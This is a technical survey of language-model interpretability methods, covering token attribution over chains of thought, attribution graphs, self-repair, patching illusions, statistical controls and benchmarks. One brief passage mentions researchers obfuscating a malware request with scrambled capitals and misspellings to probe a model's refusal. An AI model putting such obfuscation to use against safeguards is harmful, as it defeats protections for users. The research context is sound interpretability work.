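Token attribution assigns scores to words in the text instead of components inside the model. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) has a browser demo that shades each input token by how strongly a small change to its vector could affect the next prediction. To explain a predicted word, the tool computes the gradient of that word's logit with respect to each input token's vector and uses the gradient's length as the token's score. In a small Llama model, the prediction that someone was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and the prediction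 "conservative" on "the South". Because a length is never negative, the shading cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the prediction.

An attribution map explains a single prediction. After a chain of thought, the reasoning the model has just written usually influences the answer most directly, so the prompt receives little of the attribution. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this in Qwen3-8B on questions that required finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution was 26% when the model answered directly and under 10% when it reasoned first.

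Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, solve this problem by passing the credit on. Their method, CAGE, first applies an existing attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring the prompt and all the sentences generated before it. It sets negative scores to zero, scales the scores for each generated sentence so that they add up to 1, and stores them in a matrix A. The total influence of every sentence on every later one is then

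Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, A holds the direct influences, A² holds the influences that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series is finite because influence runs only from earlier text to later text.

The jacket problem shows the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose the model writes "The discount is 10 euros" and then "The price is 40 euros". For the first sentence, 40% of the direct credit goes to the price in the prompt and 60% to the discount in the prompt. For the second, 20% goes to the price in the prompt, 80% to the first sentence, and none to the discount in the prompt. Ordinary attribution would therefore give the discount no credit for the answer. CAGE gives it 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, and gives the price in the prompt 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%.

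Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received credit within 50% of an equal share. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. They also deleted prompt sentences in order of importance, and the probability of the original output fell faster with CAGE's ranking in all 80 comparisons in the main results. The average improvement was 16% on the mathematics problems and 11% on the two other datasets.

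The deletion test is the stronger evidence, because the first test rewards an even spread of credit, and passing credit through several sentences tends to spread it out. The irrelevant sentences were also easy to recognise, since each read "Unrelated sentence." CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which discards cases where a sentence made a later one less likely, so a user could miss the point where a correct premise was overruled.

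### Attribution over thousands of tokens

CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated sentence, which takes too long for a trace of several thousand tokens. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues developed, explains a whole stretch of text at once. It relies on the way attention works. What a head copies from token j to token i is a vector v_j, which depends only on the source token, multiplied by the attention weight α_ij. The contribution of token j to a stretch of text S is therefore

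contribution of j to S = v_j × (sum of α_ij over all i in S)

The program needs to compute v_j only once, however long S is. It then scores each source by how much the combined vector for S would shrink without that source's contribution, where a vector's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

FlashTrace first traces the answer back to both the prompt and the reasoning. It then traces the reasoning tokens back to the prompt, weighting each token by its score from the first pass. It multiplies the prompt scores from this second pass by the share of credit that went to the reasoning, and adds them to the prompt scores from the first. For a 5,000-token target, this took less than 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative.

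FlashTrace's gain in accuracy depended on the task. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text, FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, compared with 17% to 25% for the best alternative. The improvement was small on competition mathematics, where FlashTrace scored 0.348 on a deletion test and the next-best method scored 0.354 (lower is better).

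Pan and colleagues note that their scores measure how much information from a token reaches the target, not the token's causal effect. Their standard setting makes only one extra pass and then drops any credit still assigned to reasoning tokens, so the map can understate sources that influence the answer through a long series of steps. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) presents a method for models that reason about images. The method combines direct and indirect paths and adjusts the scores so that image and text tokens are comparable.

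In conversations with software agents, attribution scores can fade over several turns. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares direct attribution with a recursive method that traces each intermediate turn back through its own context. Two steps back from the output, direct attribution gave a non-zero score to fewer than 20% of the true source turns, while the recursive method stayed above 50% at every distance. On one dataset, adding recursion to a text-similarity search, which used no information from inside the model, raised the share of sources found from 58.5% to 80.7%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from tracing text back through earlier turns, regardless of the scoring method.

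### Which step made a later step likely

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure influence between steps by deleting them. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one piece of the prompt or reasoning at a time and runs the model over the remaining text without generating anything new. It records the average log probability of the tokens in each later step and fits a linear model:

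log P(step t) ≈ constant + sum of β_st over the earlier pieces s that are present

The standard version deletes one piece at a time, so β_st is essentially the drop in step t's log probability when piece s is missing. Each run gives the effects of one deletion on all later steps, so a trace with 100 pieces needs about 100 runs.

The result is a grid with steps on both axes, much like the attention-suppression grid in *Thought Anchors*. The *Thought Anchors* grid shows how far the model's whole prediction shifts, while AttriCoT considers only the words that the model wrote. Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on four reasoning models and five datasets. They deleted the steps that each method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the later steps became. AttriCoT produced the larger drop in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the test favoured it by measuring the same quantity that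 it estimates. Language models that ranked the steps by reading the text did far worse, in line with what Du and colleagues found.

Averaged over many traces, the scores show that the model relies heavily on the prompt at first, less as the reasoning develops, and more again between about the middle and four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model is then checking a result against the question, but they have not yet confirmed this.

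A high score means that the later step would have been less likely without the earlier one, but the answer might not have changed. Even if deleting "The discount is 10 euros" makes "The price is 40 euros" less likely, the model might still reach 40 in different words, so checking whether the answer changes requires resampling.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Most interpretability researchers use "attribution graph" to mean a graph that links features inside the model, whereas the methods above link pieces of text to each other. Such a graph can therefore reveal an intermediate step that the model never writes down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin", which seems to require identifying Texas first, although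 the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to build the graph. They first replace the model's feed-forward blocks, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that receives the same input as the block and imitates its output using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. The imitation is imperfect, so they add back the difference between each block's output and its imitation for the prompt under study, which makes the substitute model's output exactly match the original's on that prompt.

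Next, they freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values from the original run. With these fixed, the total input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from prompt tokens, earlier features and the added corrections. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_st is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input by direct routes. If a "Dallas" feature had an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature were 0.5, the edge would be 2. If all the other edges into "Texas" added up to 1, two thirds of its input would come from "Dallas".

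Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the absolute size of each edge, scales the inputs to each node so they add up to 1, and sums the influence along all paths using the same series as CAGE, A + A² + A³ + …. It then keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Many of the remaining features are near-duplicates. In one example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its initial D mattered. Researchers merge such features by hand into groups called supernodes. After grouping, the Dallas graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to features that promote the output "Austin". A second path runs from "capital" through features that promote the names of capitals in general. A direct edge also connects "Dallas" to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning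 with a learned association.

The graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it by steering, which means changing the features in the original model and checking the result. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues ran similar tests on the sum 36 + 59. In the graph, one path computed the last digit and others estimated the size of the result. Reversing the features for the final 6 of 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place, and left the size estimate mostly unaffected. But reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic. The tests are therefore better evidence that the paths are separate than that the graph describes each one exactly.

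### Exploring a graph on Neuronpedia

In 2025, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Neuronpedia makes it available in the browser. The user chooses a model and enters a prompt, and the site computes the graph for the next token.

The main view looks like the grids in earlier sections, with token positions along the horizontal axis and layers from bottom to top. Each dot is an active feature. The prompt tokens are at the bottom, and the most likely next tokens are at the top. Clicking a dot highlights its connections and lists its strongest inputs and outputs. A panel shows the feature's dashboard, including example passages.

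To explore the Dallas prompt, a user might start from "Austin" at the top and follow the strongest edges down to features for Texas and then for Dallas. The user can pin these features to a smaller diagram, merge them into named groups, and share the result as a link. The tools also let the user change the strength of a feature and see how the model's output changes.

Much of this depends on the user's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues report making many labelling mistakes even for addition, where they could check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. They concluded from the example passages that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. Features related to refusals or doubt cannot be checked this completely.

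### How much of the computation a graph captures

When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model without the corrections, it predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model's transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

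Error nodes in the graph represent the corrections that make up this difference. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs or meaning of their own, so any path traced back to one ends there. Two scores measure their effect. The completeness score is the share of node inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's importance. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because the untraceable share grows with each step along a path. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the input at every step, only 64% would remain traceable after two steps.

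Attribution graphs work much worse on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capitals and misspelt words to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Pruning removes further detail. The default setting usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers completeness by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 nodes reduced the score to 0.58. Published diagrams are usually simpler still, because researchers also leave out features they consider uninteresting, such as those that detect a mathematics problem.

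Even a complete graph describes the substitute, which might reach the same output differently from the original model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

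Frozen attention causes a different kind of gap. The graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but does not show that the head attended to "Sally" because that word followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

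Attribution graphs do not explain why an attention head selects a particular token. This gap is serious for chains of thought, because later steps use attention to retrieve earlier results. If a model retrieves the full price of a jacket when it needs the discounted price, the graph can show that the wrong number was used but not why the head selected it. Each graph also explains only one output token, so the user must first decide which token in the trace to examine.

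### Attention-aware and neuron-based tracing

An attention weight depends on how well a query at one position matches a key at another, so explaining it requires looking at both positions. If the query and key are both sums of features, the matching score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", an important pair might be a feature for "Aunt" at the end of the text and a feature for "the word after Aunt" at "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues proposed this approach and noted that it involves many pairs. With about a hundred active features at each position, there are about 10,000 for each head and each pair of positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach further by adding these pairs to attribution graphs, and applies it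 to repeated names and multiple-choice questions.

Another response is to trace the model's own neurons instead of using transcoders, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are because they used the output of the feed-forward block, where the neurons' contributions have already been mixed together. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

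They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes the attention weights, rescaling factors and other nonlinear parts before computing gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their experiments. They tested it on sentence openings that require a singular or plural verb, such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when they replaced the activation of every neuron except about 200 with that neuron's average, and lost nearly all of it when they replaced only those 200.

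Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in the version of this model trained to follow instructions. They found small groups of neurons that represent steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. The intermediate step therefore does not appear to be an artifact of the transcoder. Working with neurons also removes the need to train a transcoder and avoids the error nodes that result from its imperfect approximation.

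Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders by the size of the circuit needed to reproduce a behaviour, so their result does not show which units are better for a person reading the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders and found the transcoder features easier to interpret. Like the original method, RelP keeps attention weights fixed, so a neuron graph also does not explain why a model attended to the wrong tokens.

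## Controls and known ways the displays mislead

The corrections to attribution maps treat exact patching as the ground truth. But an exactly measured effect can still support a false claim of localisation (that a behaviour depends on particular layers, components or token positions). A cell can look unimportant because another component compensates for it, or important because of the intervention method, the choice of prompts, or chance.

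### Self-repair

Removing a component shows what it contributed only if the rest of the model behaves as before. Often, later components react to the change and make up part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. When they disabled the heads that copy the correct name, backup heads that had contributed little took over.

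McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. After they removed one attention layer, a later one compensated. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head adds 3 logits to the right answer. A backup head adds 0.5 while the first head works and 2.5 when the first is removed. Removing the first head therefore lowers the answer's logit by only 1, because the backup makes up 2 of the lost 3. Removing the backup alone lowers it by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by 3.5. A removal grid would show 1 and 0.5, and a reader who added them would get 1.5, less than half the pair's true effect.

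Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models of several families and sizes as they processed ordinary training text. Self-repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overshot the original effect. An analyst therefore cannot correct a removal grid by multiplying it by a fixed factor. Some of the repair happened without a backup component, because removing a head can shrink the final vector, and the rescaling step before the unembedding then amplifies what is left.

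One control is to remove the head while freezing the later components at their values from the normal run. This measures the head's direct effect, which is 3 in the example. Another control is to remove suspected partners together. Restoring states in a corrupted run can also reveal components that removal misses, as with the OR circuits described earlier.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching a whole activation copies a state that the model produced. Patching only part of one, such as the amount along a direction that stands for a feature or a word, creates a mixture that the model might never produce itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

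Suppose a vector contains two numbers. The first is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, but no later component reads it. The second affects the answer, but it is 0 in both runs. The vector therefore doesn't contribute to the difference between the two answers, so replacing the whole corrupted vector, (−1, 0), with the clean one, (1, 0), correctly has no effect.

Now suppose an analyst patches only the direction (1, 1). The clean and corrupted vectors differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along (1, 1) is (1, 1). The patched vector is then

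(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Patching changes the second number from 0 to 1, which changes the answer. The direction seems to carry the relevant information because its first half varies with the prompt, but the patch works only because of its second half, which stays constant without the patch. A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily find such a mixture. Makelov and colleagues found examples in the task with John and Mary and in factual recall.

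The example also suggests two controls. One is to patch the whole activation as well as the single direction. If only the single-direction patch changes the answer, the direction probably uses a dormant pathway. The other is to remove the part of the direction that later components cannot read. In the example this leaves (0, 1), along which the two runs are identical, so the patch has no effect.

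Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. Some of them had developed distributed alignment search, a method that trains directions to match a proposed step in the computation. They argued that the definition of the illusion would also rule out reasonable explanations, and that the examples were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) highlights the reply's further argument that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it does not explain how the model reached a wrong answer before anyone intervened.

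The Jacobian lens experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" also edited chosen directions, so the objection applies to it in principle. However, nobody had trained those directions to change the number of legs in the model's answer, so an accidental match of this kind is less likely.

### Where tracing points and where an edit works

Causal tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues suggested that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts, and they used this result to choose which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this approach by comparing, for each fact, a layer's tracing score with how well editing that layer's feed-forward weights replaced the fact. The scores were not a useful guide to where to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little, and which layer was edited predicted success far better than the tracing score for the particular fact.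 When the researchers tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact, the tracing score was related to success in one variant, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

Tracing identifies which state can restore a fact during one run, whereas an edit has to make the model give a new answer. A layer can write new information into the residual stream even if it never held the old information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, draws a similar distinction. Restoring a state has a well-defined effect, but that effect does not show that the mechanism is located there, since several pathways may each be enough to produce the answer.

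Later work was more favourable to localisation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that edits to the components that look up a fact held up better under new question formats and attempts to retrain the fact than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. A bright cell may therefore be a good place to repair a model, but only a trial edit can confirm this.

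### What else a head does

Recovery grids come from prompts written for one task, so they cannot show what a component does outside that task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that shows how an attention head behaves across a broad sample of text. The Anthropic researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first view is a scatter plot with one dot per head. The user chooses what the axes measure, such as the layer or the "induction score", which is high when a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Clicking a head shows dataset passages, with each token coloured by its strongest attention weight to any other token. Hovering over a token shows where that attention goes. Other panels list the tokens most involved and plot the head's internal vectors in two dimensions, where separate clusters suggest separate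 behaviours. The dashboard can also split an attention score into pairs of features, as in the attention-aware graphs described above. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts the tool for Qwen 3.5 0.8B, with a finder that ranks the model's 192 heads by such measures.

One attention head was already known to help the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. The dashboard showed that it also links the parts of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the parts of years. The model splits years after the first digit, so in 1776 the head attends from "776" to "1". The three behaviours formed separate clusters, but the description was still incomplete. When the researchers tried one year after another in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the passages nor the feature pairs had revealed.

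A second head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It also worked in sentiment classification and dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has one general job, finding content the model has marked as relevant and helping to repeat it. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

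The third case shows that even the token label on a row can mislead. This head mostly attends between places, and the researchers suspected that it attends to the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, with one city from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In one passage, for example, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a".

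The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other 51 African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. A grid would label this row "a", although the copied information about Zambia was what mattered at that position.

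Labels can also overstate how consistently a component behaves. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". In 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, which is a real tendency but a weak basis for the name. Agreement between an automated label and a published one is not strong confirmation, because the model that produced the label may have memorised the published analysis. Haklay and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments and describe components, and found signs that it had memorised at least one of the published analyses.

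The safest label for a bright cell describes the contrast that produced it, such as "carries the difference between a short and a long line in these prompts", which is what the experiment found. Calling it "the line-width head" makes a claim about all text, which needs evidence from a much broader sample.

### Explanations from random networks

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested very many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

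*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. In its simplest demonstration, the researchers gave 300 film reviews to an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. They drew a grid with layers on one axis and directions of variation on the other, and coloured each cell where the activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. Some cells were coloured, as expected when about one test in twenty passes by chance.

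The same arithmetic applies to a large recovery grid. With 80 layers and 500 tokens, testing each cell at the 5% level would mark about 2,000 of the 40,000 cells as significant even if none had a real effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 40,000, or about one in a million.

A harder problem remains after this correction, because a random network can give results that really are better than guessing. The word "terrible" indicates a negative review before any layer has processed it, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained network with many randomised versions of it:

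p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

B is the number of randomised networks. If B is 20 and none of them matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If B is 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The researchers tested probes on three tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places, and random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the test can also support a claim that a model computes something.

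A readout grid can show that the model has worked something out only if we compare where a value appears with where the input supplies it. Finding the discount in the row for the token "20" means little, since the token itself supplies it. The discount is more informative when it appears in the row where the model calculates the price, because something had to move it there.

Recovery grids can't usefully be compared with those from a fully random network, because such a network has no preference for "Paris" over "Rome" and the denominator of the recovery score would be close to zero. The paper lists milder alternatives, including randomising a single block, rotating the activations and shuffling the labels. An analyst can also patch in activations from unrelated prompts, as Dura and colleagues did. To account for the number of cells in the grid, the analyst can record the brightest cell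 in each of 99 control grids. If the brightest real cell exceeds all 99, p is 0.01 for the grid as a whole.

The paper also recommends that researchers report uncertainty, for example by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. If a cell is among the ten brightest in 95% of these samples, its rank is fairly secure, but if it is there in only 40%, another set of prompts might well have produced a different picture. These recommendations are not meant for exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm as long as someone tests it later.

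### Several explanations that all fit

More data and stricter tests do not help if different explanations fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations could in principle single out one value. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual standards for a mechanistic explanation single out one explanation.

One study used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that, when intervened on, behaved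 like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models may therefore have fewer interpretations than their size suggests, because they have to fit many tasks into the same weights, but nobody can list every circuit in a language model to check.

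*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares authors with this study, gives a minimal example of different circuits explaining the same output. Two components, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does a circuit with only B, or with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because the two single-component circuits are the same size. But if the experimenter sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1 while the circuit with only B predicts 0, which rules out that circuit. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A.

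Richer interventions can therefore rule out some rival explanations, but in a large network researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between them. Until they find some, the accurate result for this example is that either A or B is enough, and a display that highlights only A leaves out B. Self-repair makes such cases likely in language models, since a backup component is by definition another way to reach the answer.

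### Recovering a known circuit

The best way to test a localisation method is to apply it to a model whose workings are already known. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained a model to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary using a circuit they had specified, then used each method to rank the connections between the model's components. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

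For ordinary models, where the true circuit is unknown, the benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked connections and measures how much the resulting circuit's behaviour differs from the full model's. It averages this difference over many circuit sizes, and the best score is 0.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, names (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names (lower is better) |
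|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The learned mask is trained to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's output. Exact patching, the usual standard for judging the other methods, was the best in GPT-2 but far behind in Qwen, and it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it takes so long to run that they had to use fewer examples. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together. A score as low as 0.28 suggests that the ranking was partly reversed, not just noisy.

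Methods that score whole components, as most grids do, did worse than those that score connections. On the known circuit, attribution patching scored 0.73 for connections but 0.30 for components, and a version with integrated gradients reached 0.62. These results come from a single artificial model, which may be easier or harder to analyse than one that learned the task by itself. They are still a good reason not to treat a grid of exact patching scores as the true circuit.

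The benchmark also tested how well methods find particular variables inside an activation, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Distributed alignment search did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's raw numbers. But distributed alignment search trains directions, and this kind of search can produce the dormant-pathway illusion, so its good results on this test do not settle the dispute about that illusion.

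### Predicting which solutions survive a rewording

None of these tests involves a long chain of thought. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which its organisers planned to announce in July 2026, is meant to test whether internal evidence can provide useful information about difficult mathematical reasoning. In the task described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive an olympiad-level problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. The types include rephrasing the problem, renaming variables, adding irrelevant information, introducing typing errors and removing a necessary premise.

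Mathematicians wrote a short program for each problem that computes the answer, so the organisers can generate many variants. Using new names in one problem lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 60% to 20%, and rephrasing another lowered GPT-5.2's from 100% to 60%. The organisers planned 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems, each combined with at least eight models, and a final leaderboard on 1 December 2026.

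In early trials on one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the internal state at the last input token was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. This is barely distinguishable from guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its chain of thought was right 69% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. The rules allow entrants to use any signal, including token probabilities, so a high score alone would not show that anyone had understood the mechanism. It would be useful to compare the best entry that uses the model's internal state with the best that does not.

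### Minimum checks for a published grid

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, match common pitfalls in the field with checks that a reviewer could ask for, such as random baselines and several sets of prompts. Reviewers also need working code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them produced by AI agents, and over 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility. With the code and prompts available, five checks cover most of the failures described above:

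1. Repeat the intervention on random regions. The random cells should match the bright ones in number, depth and type of token. Because a large grid contains some bright cells by chance, as the random BERT did, the brightest random result matters as well as the average.
2. Repeat it on reworded prompts. Change the names, the order and the format, and add some ordinary text if the claim is about what a component does in general. The line-width head looked as if it had one job only because researchers had studied it on one task.
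3. Measure the chosen cells on held-out examples, meaning prompts that played no part in choosing them. The brightest of thousands of noisy cells owes some of its brightness to luck and will usually look weaker the second time. Niu and colleagues followed this rule when they chose layers for their bar-chart experiment.
4. Add a second metric that suits the claim. The raw change in logits exposes recovery scores inflated by a small denominator. If the purpose of the grid is to choose where to edit a model, the second metric should be the success of the edit, since causal tracing scores did not predict it.
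5. Remove the bright cells from the clean run, first one at a time and then together. A large joint effect after small separate ones is a sign of self-repair or of alternative pathways. If the original patch changed only one direction, patch the whole activation too, to check for a dormant pathway.

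## What user studies have found

A grid can pass all five checks and still mislead its reader. Lincroft and colleagues cite two earlier findings of this kind, both about methods that score how much each part of an input matters. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists over-trusted the output of interpretability tools and drew conclusions the methods could not support. Schuff and colleagues found that end users assumed that the highlighted parts of an input caused a prediction, even where the model did not rely on them.

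Studies of newer displays have measured how easy people find them to use, how well people understand the model afterwards, and whether they judge its answers more accurately. Results often differ between these measures, so a display that people like and find easy to use may not help them notice a wrong answer.

### Patching by drag and drop

PatchLens fills its grid with words from the logit lens, with darker shading for higher probabilities. Clicking a cell lists the ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the earlier positions and layers that could have contributed to it. To patch, the user enters two prompts and drags a cell from one grid onto the same layer of the other. A third grid then shows the patched run, with one colour for cells that changed and another for cells the patch could not affect.

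Lincroft and colleagues limited the tool to patching one cell at a time to keep the idea simple. They also kept to the plain logit lens because the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens need fitting for each model. Guided lessons supply prompts that the lesson author has already tested, so that a beginner's first experiments give clear results.

### A workshop and a pilot

Before designing the tool, the team held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research. The students ran the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B in a programming notebook and then explored questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished the exercise found something potentially interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several middle layers, but the last layer's top prediction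 was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

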